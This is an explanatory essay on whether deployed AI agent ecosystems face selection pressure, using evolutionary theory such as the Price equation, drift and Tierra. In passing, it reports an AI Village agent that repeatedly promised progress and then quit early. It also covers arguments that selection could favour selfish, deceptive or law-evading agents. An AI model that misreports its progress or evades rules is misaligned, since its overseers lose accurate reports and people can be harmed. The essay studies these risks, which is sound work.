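# Whether deployed AI agent ecosystems are ever free of selection pressure

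## What it means to say that AI agents have no fitness function

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as running code, sending messages and editing files, and it can continue a task unsupervised. Many agents now run at the same time, and they form an agent ecosystem when they share an environment, can affect one another, and were set up by different people or for different tasks. People often describe these populations as having "no fitness function". The phrase comes from evolutionary computing, where a fitness function is an explicit score that a designer writes to decide which variants the system keeps or copies.

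Whether AI agents lack a fitness function matters for explaining emergent behaviour, meaning a group pattern that no designer specified for any single agent. Suppose hundreds of agents flatter their users. If people have been dropping the agents that don't flatter, their choices cause the pattern and will keep shaping later agents. If all the agents run on one model that flatters by default, the cause was present from the start, and switching to a different model would remove that cause.

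### What a deployed agent consists of

The language model inside an agent retains nothing between calls. According to *Phronix* (2026), the model's only record of earlier work is what the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, puts back into its prompt. The harness chooses the instructions and memories that go into the prompt, offers the model a set of tools, runs the tool call the model returns, and passes the result back for the next step.

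The parts of an agent are easy to see in OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people run on their own machines, because most of them are text files. Its documentation page *Agent workspace* lists a file of operating instructions, a file for persona and tone, a file of the user's preferences, a folder of skills (written procedures for particular jobs), a dated log for each day and an optional file of long-term memory. An agent's configuration is everything that distinguishes it from another agent on the same model: its instructions, persona file, tools, skills and settings. Its memory is what it accumulates as it runs.

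The web page Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a group of agents at Northeastern University that shows how much these parts can vary. One agent runs on Claude Opus 4 and two others on Kimi K2.5, each with its own persona and workspace. A timer wakes them about every half hour, so they act without a request. They can edit their own files, and when they needed email, they installed a mail program and wrote down how they had done it. One of them, Flux, came from a conversation with another agent instead of being set up by a person. The agents are more than separate programs running at the same time because they message each other and post on the same sites, so text that one agent writes can end up in another's prompt.

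### A search with a score, and a population that simply runs

The clearest contrast is with evolutionary program search, in which a language model writes variants of a program and a score decides which variants survive. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that alters some of the better programs and an evaluator, called the "fitness function", that runs each new program and assigns it a number. In one example, the system searches for a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four. The score is the number of links minus a penalty for each forbidden shape, and the programs whose networks score well become the parents of the next round.

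Such systems usually add a correctness check, which rejects wrong outputs before they can persist or spread. When engineers applied AlphaEvolve to encryption code in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only programs that were both correct and top-ranked went back into the database, so no new programs were derived from one that ran fast but encrypted incorrectly.

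*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate rule. Its system sorts programs into a grid by features such as complexity, and a program takes a place only if it has run successfully and the place is either empty or held by a program with a lower score. A low-scoring program can therefore survive if its features are unusual. Three long-running agents write the programs, one for each sub-population, and each agent submits 30 candidates. The agents stay until the end of the run however badly their programs do, so even in this very explicit case the fitness function applies only to programs.

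The AI Village is a long-running project in which 27 agents, running on various models and sharing a group chat, work eight hours a day on goals such as opening merchandise stores or reducing global poverty. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer and found, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, that the agents often have no score to check on complex tasks. One agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeatedly promised progress and then quit 80 minutes early. A program that performed like this in AlphaEvolve would have dropped out of the population, but the Village sent the agent automatic reminders until it went back to work.

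There is also no correctness check to stop one agent's mistake from spreading to the rest of the group. Kozobarich describes how other agents can pick up a hallucination, document it and build decisions on it. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), OpenClaw also has no mechanism of its own for evaluating content, and an agent's output goes straight to the user or to the next platform.

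### Three readings of the phrase

None of this concerns how the underlying models came about. Developers train a model by adjusting it, step by step, to do better on an explicit objective, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, call this the most salient selection pressure in the making of today's most powerful systems. The phrase "no fitness function" is about what happens to agents afterwards, and there it can mean quite different things:

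- Nobody wrote a score. This is a claim about designers, and anyone with access to the code and the operating rules can check it.
- Nothing keeps or copies agents because of their traits. This is a claim that there is no selection, since selection takes place when people or software keep or copy variants with a trait more often than others because of that trait.
- Such effects exist but are too weak to matter. This is a claim about selection pressure, which is how strongly a trait affects a variant's chance of staying or of leaving copies.

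AI agents can be under selection even when nobody scores them, though people often assume otherwise. In an invented example, a firm gives each of its 100 employees an assistant running on the same model, but 50 assistants have a blunt persona file and 50 have a flattering one. The firm measures nothing and removes nobody's assistant, but employees may copy each other's files. Each month, one in five employees with a blunt assistant switches to a flattering file, and one in ten with a flattering assistant switches to a blunt file. After one month 55 of the assistants are flattering, and in the long run about 67 are. The tone of a file therefore affects its chance of spreading, even though nobody wrote a score.

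This is implicit selection, which results from what people or systems happen to keep, without a written fitness function. The retention rule is whatever decides in practice what stays. In the firm it is an employee's choice, and elsewhere it might be a download ranking or a policy for deleting old memories. Some researchers deliberately set up selection without a fitness function. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulate agents that evolve by reproduction, mutation and selection without explicit rewards or learning objectives.

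The opposite mistake is to see a population change and conclude that selection caused it. Suppose the employees copied files at random. The number of flattering assistants would still change from month to month by chance alone, which is called drift. A neutral model assumes that all copying is random, and researchers use it as a null model to test whether they need selection to explain their data.

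Suppose that whenever employees copy an assistant's file, they ask the language model to tidy it, and the model softens blunt wording each time. The firm could end up with flattering assistants even though no employee preferred one. Transmission bias, a systematic change in content as people or programs copy or rewrite it, can make a population converge in this way without selection. Something similar happened in the AI Village, where agents summarise their memory files when these grow too long. Kozobarich found that after enough rounds, the conclusions remained but the doubts attached to them had gone.

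Even in experiments, it can be hard to tell whether selection caused a change. In a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, the better-scoring half of the agents survived each generation of a game about giving, and agents built on one model became more cooperative. The study could not rule out that rewriting strategies between generations, rather than selection, caused the change. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition for this reason.

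Agents can also change by learning. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) distinguish a Darwinian process, where each individual's inherited behaviour is fixed and only the mix of individuals shifts, from a Lamarckian one, where individuals also learn and pass on what they learned. An OpenClaw agent that rewrites its own instructions after a mistake has changed without any other agent dropping out.

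*What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) illustrates how weak selection can be when each decision rests on only a few tests. It examines software that proposes edits to an agent's files, plays a few test games and accepts an edit only if the edited agent does better. Suppose a component raises the agent's success rate from about 84 to 88 per cent. In theory, with three games per decision, the software should accept an edit that deletes this component 0.87 times as often as an edit with no effect. With ten games, it should do so 0.73 times as often.

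In the actual runs with three games, the accepted edits contained 29 losses across five tracked components, close to the 30.2 expected from the rate of proposed deletions, so there was hardly any filtering. With ten games, losses fell to 0.14 of the expected number, though this estimate is rough (the interval runs from 0 to 0.34). Both cases had a score, but with three games the score depended mostly on luck. A population can therefore have a fitness function and almost no effective selection on a particular trait, which is the reverse of the firm's situation.

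*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an extreme case of selection. Each copy of an agent leaves a fixed number of new copies if it takes the rewarded action and none otherwise. If all the copies behave alike, the line dies out the first time the environment rewards a different action. This reproduction rule is an assumption, not a measurement of deployed agents, whose owners are presumably far more forgiving.

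### What can be selected, and who does the keeping

People and software can keep or copy the parts of an agent separately, so we can't say whether there is selection until we specify what might be selected.

Models are the largest unit. Developers decide which to release and which to replace, users decide which to run, and regulators may ban some. Hammond and colleagues compare these choices to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and replicates, and they write that replacing models based on how they perform after release could become more relevant in future.

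Configurations change hands more easily, since a persona file is a page of text. OpenClaw lets people publish theirs so that others can inspect and install them. Users and developers determine which setups persist by keeping them, abandoning them or borrowing someone else's. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models this process with 512 users who imitate assistants that perform better. In the model, each assistant has an exact reward total, but real users mostly have to rely on impressions and may copy assistants they like over ones that perform well.

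Memory entries are the smallest unit and probably the one with the fastest turnover. The user, the agent itself or an automatic rule may decide which entries to keep. In the AI Village, for example, each agent decides what to record after 40 actions. One automatic rule is a fitness function. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* feature, which is off by default, scores short-term notes on six weighted signals and moves those that pass its thresholds into long-term memory. The signals are relevance (0.30), frequency (0.24), the variety of queries that brought up the note (0.15), recency (0.15), recurrence over several days (0.10) and richness of concepts (0.06). None of them measures whether the note is true. When a user switches the feature on, the agent's memories do have a fitness function that someone wrote, even if no score ranks the agents themselves.

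Shared messages and skills spread from one agent to another. Which skills are kept depends on the users who install them and the registry that ranks them. OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub, uses stars and downloads to improve ranking and visibility. Such a ranking does not necessarily favour good skills. A skill that gains a few early downloads by luck may become easier to find and so gain more, in which case its popularity is not evidence that any of its traits helped it. Which messages are kept often depends on other agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) notes that agents earn no reward or token for taking part in Moltbook, a social network for agents. Their votes still decide which posts are most visible.

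Selection can act on an agent's memories even when it doesn't act on the agent itself. For example, someone may run the same model with the same persona file for a year out of habit, while a memory rule discards most of what the agent writes down.

### Competition without selection

Deployed agents compete for users, money and attention, but competition alone does not show that they are under selection pressure. Hammond and colleagues note in a footnote that selection pressures are not the same as competitive pressures, which might be present even where adaptation is impossible.

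Competition produces selection only if losing affects which agents stay in use or what people copy. Suppose ten agents try to buy the same concert tickets for ten different owners, and the one with the fastest connection wins every day. If all the owners keep their agents and nobody copies the winner's setup, next month's population will be the same as this month's, and no selection will have occurred.

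Selection can also occur without competition. By default, ClawHub hides any skill that more than three different users have reported. It hides the skill because users objected to something about it, and would do so even if that skill were the only one in the registry.

Competition does shape what selection favours when the retention rule ranks agents against each other. One agent's loss is then another's gain, and Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that traits such as aggression and deception would spread under those conditions. Determining whether a given ecosystem meets them requires knowing what its users, developers and software keep, which evidence of rivalry between the agents cannot show.

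## The theory of populations without selection

Biologists have worked out over decades what conditions a population must meet before selection can act on it. These conditions don't depend on genes, so they apply to persona files and memory entries as well as to animals. The same theory describes how populations behave without selection, when they can still change a great deal.

### Three conditions for selection

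Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, listed the three conditions for selection that most later writers start from: individuals in the population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential copying), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Later versions require only that offspring inherit the trait itself. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why with an example. If tall individuals have more offspring and their children take after them, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer makes a difference by then.

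The hypothetical firm whose employees copy each other's persona files meets all three conditions. The files differ in tone, a copy keeps the tone of the original, and employees switch to flattering files more readily than to blunt ones. Selection on tone would stop if any one condition failed. If all 100 assistants had the same file, employees would have nothing to choose between. If the software gave every new copy a random tone, employees' preferences would not affect next month's mix of tones. And if employees copied blunt and flattering files equally often, the mix could change only through chance or rewriting.

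Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he mentioned cultural inheritance as one that would work. He also denied that selection requires scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other.

*Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a 1985 passage in which Lewontin called his conditions necessary and sufficient, and added that any trait that meets them "may be expected to evolve". Godfrey-Smith shows that a trait can meet the conditions without evolving. In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, richer people have more children and rich parents tend to have rich children, but children tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents. With the right numbers, this decline cancels the effect of richer people having more children, and the distribution of wealth stays the same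 in every generation. So a population that isn't changing may still be under selection.

### Splitting a change into selection and transmission

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to separate such tendencies. The Price equation divides the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it like this:

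Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is the value of the trait in one variant. If a flattering configuration counts as 1 and a plain one as 0, the average, z̄, is the share of configurations that flatter.
- Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round of copying to the next.
- w is a variant's fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves in the next round, and w̄ is the average of w.
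- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies, and zero if the two are unrelated.
- Δz is the difference between a variant's own trait and the average trait of its copies. It is zero if copying is faithful.
- E is an average over all the variants, so E(w Δz) gives more weight to changes in variants that leave many copies.

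Suppose that 50 of 100 configurations are flattering and the other 50 are plain. The flattering ones leave 1.2 copies each on average and the plain ones leave 1.0, so the next round has 60 flattering and 50 plain configurations. The average fitness is 1.1, and the covariance between fitness and flattery is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 1.1 gives a rise of 4.5 percentage points in the flattering share, from 50 to 54.5 per cent. Copying is faithful, so the selection term accounts for all of the rise.

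Now suppose that memory updates also make 10 per cent of the plain copies flattering. Five of the 50 plain copies change, so 65 of the 110 copies are flattering, or 59.1 per cent. The transmission term is 0.05 divided by 1.1, which adds another 4.5 points, so selection and transmission each account for half of the rise.

The same arithmetic covers cases where one process is missing or the two pull in opposite directions:

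| What happens in one round, starting from 50% flattering | Selection term (points) | Transmission term (points) | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering files leave 1.2 copies, plain ones 1.0 | +4.5 | 0 | 54.5% |
| The same, and 10% of plain copies turn flattering | +4.5 | +4.5 | 59.1% |
| All files leave 1.0 copies, and 10% of plain copies turn flattering | 0 | +5.0 | 55.0% |
| Flattering files leave 1.2 copies, plain ones 1.0, and one flattering copy in twelve turns plain | +4.5 | −4.5 | 50.0% |
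| Plain files leave 1.2 copies, flattering ones 1.0, and 30% of plain copies turn flattering | −4.5 | +16.4 | 61.8% |

Selection alone multiplies the ratio of flattering to plain configurations by 1.2 each round, so after ten rounds the ratio is about 6.2 to 1 and flattering configurations make up 86 per cent of the total. Transmission alone, with equal copying and 10 per cent of plain copies changing to flattering ones each round, brings their share to 83 per cent. Someone who saw only the first and last rounds could hardly tell which process had caused the change.

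Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulates 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each new singer learns from five singers in the previous generation, and the trait is how unpredictable a song is. In the first scenario, simpler songs attract more learners. In the second, learners pick their teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, complicated songs attract more learners because they carry prestige, but forgetting outweighs this effect. Songs get simpler in all three scenarios, and the graphs look almost identical, even though selection favours simplicity in the first, is absent in the second and favours complexity in the third.

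This matters more for culture than for genes. Cells copy DNA without regard to what it encodes, so for genes the transmission term is usually about zero and a steady trend is good evidence of selection. People tend to change what they pass on, and in consistent directions. Language models that rewrite text presumably do the same, but experiments are needed to measure how large the effect is.

Some experiments on people remove selection. In a transmission chain, each person hears a story and retells it to the next. Every version has exactly one successor, so no version can leave more copies than any other. Nettle reports that the stories still change quickly and in systematic directions, and that such chains have produced regular grammar and the rhythmic patterns found in music around the world. A population without selection can therefore develop features that look designed.

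Change outside the selection term can therefore be systematic. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, which applies the Price equation to online communities, labels this remainder "stochastic forces". That label would be misleading for a group of agents whose shared model softens every file it edits.

### What the equation leaves open

Critics of the Price equation, including Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen, have called it a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank accepts that the equation is an identity but replies that much of mathematics consists of rewriting things in a more useful form. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning football does need to be told that the aim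 is to score more goals. In his view, the equation defines selection and does not predict anything. The figure of 86 per cent after ten rounds needed the extra assumption that flattering files would go on leaving 1.2 copies.

The even split between selection and transmission depends partly on which version of the equation is used. In the worked example, flattering files are copied more and their copies never change, so the plain files, whose copies do change, make up less than half of the next round. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers a version that leaves fitness out of the transmission term. On that version, transmission accounts for 5.0 points of the 9.1-point rise and selection for 4.1. Godfrey-Smith argues that neither version is better in principle, because 0.45 of a point comes from the two processes acting together and each version counts it in a different term. The difference is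 small here, but it would grow if the most popular configurations also changed most in copying.

A more serious problem is that the covariance can be positive by accident. If five employees copy flattering files this month by chance, the selection term will be positive. Gardner replaces each variant's actual number of copies with its expected number, which removes luck from the term. Godfrey-Smith doubts that this is enough, since a result can match its expected value and still be an accident.

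A trait can also spread because it is bundled with another trait. If the flattering persona file comes in a package with a fast search tool, and people install the package for the tool, flattering configurations will leave more copies even though flattery did not cause the copying. Nettle defines selection as a non-zero covariance. Godfrey-Smith also requires that differences in the trait help cause the differences in copying, so on that stricter view there is selection for the tool but not for flattery. His definition is more useful for anyone who wants to intervene, because removing the flattery would not make the package less popular. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes later work that builds this kind of "what if" question into the mathematics.

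A covariance of zero doesn't rule out selection either. If users drop both the assistants that write very short answers and those that write very long ones, the average length may stay the same and length may have zero covariance with fitness. The covariance can show this selection if z instead measures how far an assistant's answers are from the average length, which Frank's version of the equation allows.

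An analyst also has to decide how long a "round" lasts. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of two types that each split into two, one faster than the other. If one type splits every day and the other every two days, one individual of each will have become 16 and 4 after four days, although every individual of both types left exactly two offspring. A skill that users pass on within a day can outgrow one that they pass on within a week in the same way, and a count of copies per skill would not show the difference unless it also recorded time.

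Finally, the equation requires that each variant can be traced to its parents. Nettle points out that this is often impossible in human culture. When two people work out a theory over many emails, each influences the other repeatedly, so neither is the ancestor. A downloaded persona file has a clear parent, but there is no clear parent for a note that an agent writes after reading forty posts by other agents, some of them replies to its own. Selection on such notes may be undefined rather than zero.

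### When chance outweighs selection

In a small population, chance can determine which variants survive even when one has a real advantage. This effect is called drift, and its strength relative to selection depends on two quantities. The selection coefficient, s, is the size of the advantage, so a variant that leaves 1.01 copies for every 1.00 left by its rival has an s of 0.01. The effective population size, N, is the size of a simplified population in which every member has the same chance of being copied and which drifts as much as the real one. Drift far outweighs selection when N times s is well below 1.

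Compare 10 variants with 10,000, each time with a 1 per cent advantage for flattery. For 10 variants, N times s is 0.1, and for 10,000 it is 100. The geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula in 1962 for the chance that one type eventually replaces the other. For variants with a single parent, it is approximately

(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where p is the share that the favoured type starts with. If half of 10 configurations flatter, flattery takes over with a probability of 52.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if it had no advantage. With 10,000 configurations it is practically certain to take over.

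The contrast is just as large for a new variant that starts as a single copy. Among 10 configurations, its chance of taking over is 10.9 per cent, hardly more than the 10 per cent it would have without the advantage. Among 10,000, its chance is nearly 200 times what it would be without the advantage, though still only about 2 per cent, because most new variants die out by bad luck while rare.

Selection outweighs chance in large populations because it always pushes the same way. Starting from an even split between two types, a 1 per cent advantage adds about a quarter of a percentage point per round to the favoured type's share. Random copying in a population of 10,000 typically moves the share by about half a point per round, but these steps mostly cancel. After 100 rounds, selection has moved the share from 50 to 73 per cent, while chance has typically moved it by 5 points or less. In a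 population of 10, chance typically moves the share by about 16 points in one round, and one type usually disappears after about 14 rounds.

The number of agents can greatly overstate the effective population size. If 10,000 people each copy one of ten configurations to set up an assistant, and chance determined which ten were available, the effective size is about ten. A large ecosystem in which everyone copies from a few templates may therefore drift as much as a small one.

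In *Random drift and culture change* (2004), Bentley, Hahn and Shennan tested a neutral model, in which variants are copied at random and new ones are occasionally invented, against data on first names, ancient pottery and patents. In both the model and the data, a few variants were very common and most were rare. Such a distribution is therefore weak evidence that the most popular variants are better. The match doesn't prove that parents choose names at random, though, since other processes can produce similar distributions.

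### What variation and inheritance do by themselves

In *Biology's First Law* (2010), McShea and Brandon argued that wherever there is variation and heredity, diversity and complexity tend to increase unless selection or some constraint opposes the increase. They call this the zero-force evolutionary law, by analogy with Newton's law about bodies on which no force acts. One of their illustrations is a new picket fence. The pickets start out identical but become less alike as each one suffers its own accidents, such as a chip or a patch of peeling paint.

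Assistants that edit their own files should behave like the pickets. Suppose 100 of them start with the same persona file and each makes small random edits, while nobody copies or deletes a file. If each edit randomly moves an assistant one step towards or away from formality, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of edits, reaching about ten steps after 100 edits. The group becomes more varied without any selection.

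Random copying works against this, because a copy that replaces another file can eliminate a variant. In a population of 100 with no new edits, the chance that two randomly picked files differ falls by 1 per cent per round, to 37 per cent of its initial value after 100 rounds. McShea and Brandon's tendency therefore shows up most clearly between lines that don't replace each other. For example, if two firms' employees never exchange files, drift makes the firms more different from each other even as the files within each firm become more alike.

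Their claim is useful for agents mainly because it implies that convergence, rather than divergence, needs explaining. If separately owned assistants become more alike over a year, something has overcome their tendency to diverge. The cause could be selection, but it could also be random copying between them or a shared model that rewrites every file in the same style.

### Whether lasting longer counts as selection

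People may uninstall agents they dislike without copying the ones they like. Biologists disagree about whether such a population is under selection. Lewontin's 1970 wording covers both survival and reproduction, whereas his later wording covers only the number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which one type dies more often from disease and nobody reproduces. He calls this culling and prefers to say that it can be part of evolution by natural selection but is not sufficient for it. He describes this as a choice about where to draw a border through a grey area.

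Other researchers count survival as a form of reproduction. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* defines an individual's fitness as its number of offspring at a later time, plus one if the individual is still alive. Under this definition, culling enters the selection term of the Price equation directly. If users uninstall 10 of 50 blunt assistants and none of 50 flattering ones, the share of flattering assistants rises from 50 to 55.6 per cent, and selection accounts for the whole increase.

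The definition of selection matters less than what culling can do. Culling removes variants without supplying new ones, so culling blunt assistants, for example, changes the population only until none are left. When variants are copied with small alterations, change can continue indefinitely, because each successful variant becomes the starting point for many slightly different ones. Selection can build complicated features this way, but not by culling fixed individuals alone.

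Agents that rewrite their own files can change, however. The biologist Ford Doolittle argued in *Natural selection through survival alone, and the possibility of Gaia* (2014) that things which last longer have more time to acquire further features that help them last. An assistant still installed after a year may have edited its instructions hundreds of times, and its owner could have uninstalled it after any edit that made it annoying. The remaining assistants would then have accumulated many tolerable edits without any copying. Uninstalling that depends on a trait is therefore worth treating as selection, though it usually works more slowly than selection with copying because a good edit stays in one assistant.

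### Zero selection as an idealisation

One defence of the idea of populations without selection compares it with the Hardy-Weinberg model, which geneticists have used since 1908. If a gene has two variants with shares p and q, and individuals mate at random, the model predicts that a share p² of individuals will have two copies of one variant, q² two copies of the other, and 2pq one of each. With p at 0.6, the shares are 36, 16 and 48 per cent, and they stay the same in every later generation. The model assumes an infinite population with no selection, mutation or migration. No real population meets these assumptions, but the predictions are often close, and geneticists can infer from a clear departure that one of the assumptions has failed. On this view, the assumption of zero selection is never exactly true either, but it is sometimes accurate enough to use.

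Selection on a particular trait can be exactly zero, even though the Hardy-Weinberg model can't hold exactly because no population is infinite. In a transmission chain, every version leaves one successor, so selection is zero by design. It is also zero for a trait that is identical in all the agents, and whenever nobody is copying or removing agents. These conditions do occur, but the last two end as soon as a difference appears or people start to choose. In a large population over a long period, a slight preference for one variant is hard to rule out.

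Godfrey-Smith distinguishes idealisation from approximation. To idealise is to imagine a simpler system than the real one, such as a population in which all generations begin and end together. To approximate is to accept a description that is only roughly true, as when someone who is 5 feet 11 inches tall gives their height as 6 feet. A neutral model in which every configuration has the same chance of being copied is an idealisation. If flattering files have a tiny advantage in a particular ecosystem, saying that it has no selection on tone is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the size of that advantage.

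With a 1 per cent advantage and 10 configurations, ignoring selection causes almost no error. With 10,000 configurations, the error depends on the number of rounds. The share of flattering files rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent in ten rounds, to 73 per cent in 100 and to more than 99 per cent in 500. An analyst can therefore leave selection out when explaining last month's behaviour, but not when forecasting several hundred rounds ahead.

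Whether selection can be left out also depends on the size of the other processes. If half the copies are flattering and rewriting turns 10 per cent of the plain ones flattering each round, the flattering share rises by 5 percentage points, while a 1 per cent copying advantage adds a quarter of a point. An account that left out selection would then still be roughly right about why flattery spread. The approximation applies to one trait over one period, so a population can be nearly free of selection on tone and under strong selection on, say, its agents' running costs.

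### Earlier artificial populations without a score

Researchers in artificial life, who build computer systems with some of the properties of living things, met this problem long before language-model agents existed. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray first ran in 1990, a population of small programs copied itself within a shared block of memory, and the computer introduced occasional copying errors. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest, but it removed programs sooner if they made errors while running.

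Ray did not score programs on how good they were. But a program that copied itself faster left more copies before the reaper removed it, so selection occurred anyway. Ray's original program was 80 instructions long. Shorter ones soon appeared, including parasites of 45 instructions that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Tierra thus clearly had strong selection without a fitness function. Ray wrote its retention rule, the reaper, but put nothing in it about parasites.

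Norman Packard's *Intrinsic Adaptation in a Simple Model for Evolution* (1989) distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic adaptation. Adaptation is extrinsic when the designer specifies a fitness function, as in AlphaEvolve, and intrinsic when survival and reproduction depend only on what happens inside the system. In Packard's model, simulated bugs searched a grid for food, reproduced when they had stored enough and died when they ran out. An ecosystem of deployed agents falls between the two. Nobody has specified a fitness function for the agents, but people outside the population often decide which ones to keep and copy.

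Without a score, researchers need some other way to tell whether a variant lasted because of its traits or through luck. In 1992, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed measuring how long each component of an evolving system persists and how much it is used. They and their colleagues later added a neutral shadow, a second population that runs alongside the real one for comparison. Whenever an individual in the real population reproduces or dies, a randomly chosen individual in the shadow does the same. Mutations occur at the same rate in both. If variants in the real population last much longer than any in the shadow, luck is a poor explanation for their persistence.

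The shadow population goes through the same growth and crashes as the real one, which a simple formula for drift would leave out. To build a shadow for deployed agents, a researcher would need a record of which configurations people copied and deleted, and when. The shadow's configurations would also need the same rewriting as the real ones. Otherwise, a trait that spread because the model kept adding it would look like a product of selection.

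The simulation by Bejjani and colleagues continues this line of work on a much larger scale, with over 60,000 agents on a map of more than a million squares. Each agent is a small neural network that needs water, energy and biomass. An agent that has gathered enough can create a child, which receives a copy of its parent's network with small random changes. The agents receive no reward and do not learn, so their behaviour changes only through births, deaths and mutations.

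In one run on a beach, agents without a sense of direction kept wandering onto land and dying far from water. Their biomass stayed on land, so the water could feed fewer and fewer agents, and the population died out after about 185,000 steps. In another run, agents had a built-in compass, and at around 150,000 steps some began to walk inland for the stranded biomass and return to the water. They cleared the beach within about 50,000 steps, and the population survived until the run ended at two million steps. Across repeated trials, agents with a compass developed this behaviour every time on maps of at least 256 by 256 squares and less reliably on smaller ones.

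Nobody had specified foraging trips as a goal, and the first agents had random networks. Selection is the natural explanation, because only agents that could return to water lived to have children. Bejjani and colleagues describe comparisons that vary factors such as sensors, map size, mutation rate and resource rules, but all of them keep selection on. Picking parents at random would test the explanation directly, because compasses and mutations would remain but finding food would no longer help an agent reproduce.

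## Arguments about whether deployed agents are under selection

An experimenter can remove selection from a simulation by picking parents at random. Nobody runs deployed agents that way, so most of the dispute about them has relied on arguments instead of tests. Participants largely accept the same conditions for selection but disagree about what follows from them.

### The case that selection is hard to avoid

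Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the argument that most of the others respond to. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection acts on any population that meets Lewontin's three conditions, whether or not its members are alive.
2. AI agents will form such a population. Users will adapt them to different jobs, developers will carry features over into later systems, and companies with weak designs will copy stronger ones.
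3. Competition between companies and between countries will punish developers who hold their agents back for the sake of safety.
4. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions that let altruism evolve among animals will probably not hold between AIs and humans.

He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

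Hendrycks illustrates the effect of competition with a fictional future in which some companies instruct their agents never to break the law and others instruct theirs not to get caught breaking it. Agents with the looser instruction can do everything the others can and more, so they will sometimes get better results, and rivals will copy them. He thinks one careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful ones will build agents that win more business.

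The claim that agents are under selection needs only the first two premises. Persona files and skills already vary and keep their text when copied, so the argument only has to assume that people copy some of them more often because of a trait. Hendrycks says only that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development". In a small population, a very small advantage would satisfy Lewontin's conditions but affect the outcome less than chance does. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that there is usually some selection than to the claim that selection determines what agents are like.

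In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a related objection. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but call those conditions minimal. Following Godfrey-Smith, they treat "Darwinian" as a matter of degree. A population is more Darwinian if, for example, copying is accurate, variants differ by small steps, and success depends on an individual's own features instead of accident. AI development scores low on some of these measures. Engineers redesign systems in large leaps and can partly predict the results, and companies borrow so many features from each other that it is hard to tell which system descends from which.

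This objection is stronger for models than for the smaller parts of an agent. A new model may combine ideas from many laboratories, whereas a skill downloaded from a registry is an exact copy with a single parent.

Hammond and colleagues expect replacement after release to matter more in future. They distinguish selection for undesirable dispositions from selection for undesirable capabilities, and note that the two can depend on each other, since an agent might become more deceptive only after it is able to deceive reliably. So a population might be under no selection for deceptiveness today but under strong selection for it after a model upgrade, even if users keep rewarding the same things. They also suggest that researchers may be able to test theories of selection pressure more quickly on AI systems than on living things.

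### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. AlphaEvolve is a breeder scenario, and Tierra, an artificial world of self-copying programs, is an ecosystem scenario.

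Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term "ecosystem scenario" for a kind of selection. According to Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they describe fitness functions in such settings as "emergent, rather than human-determined". People who say that deployed agents have no fitness function because nobody has written a score are often describing something like this scenario.

They also think that some current methods are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and test the new versions. Boudry replies that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which versions leave descendants. He seems right about this system. Deployed agents fit the ecosystem scenario better, because usually no benchmark determines which of them people keep.

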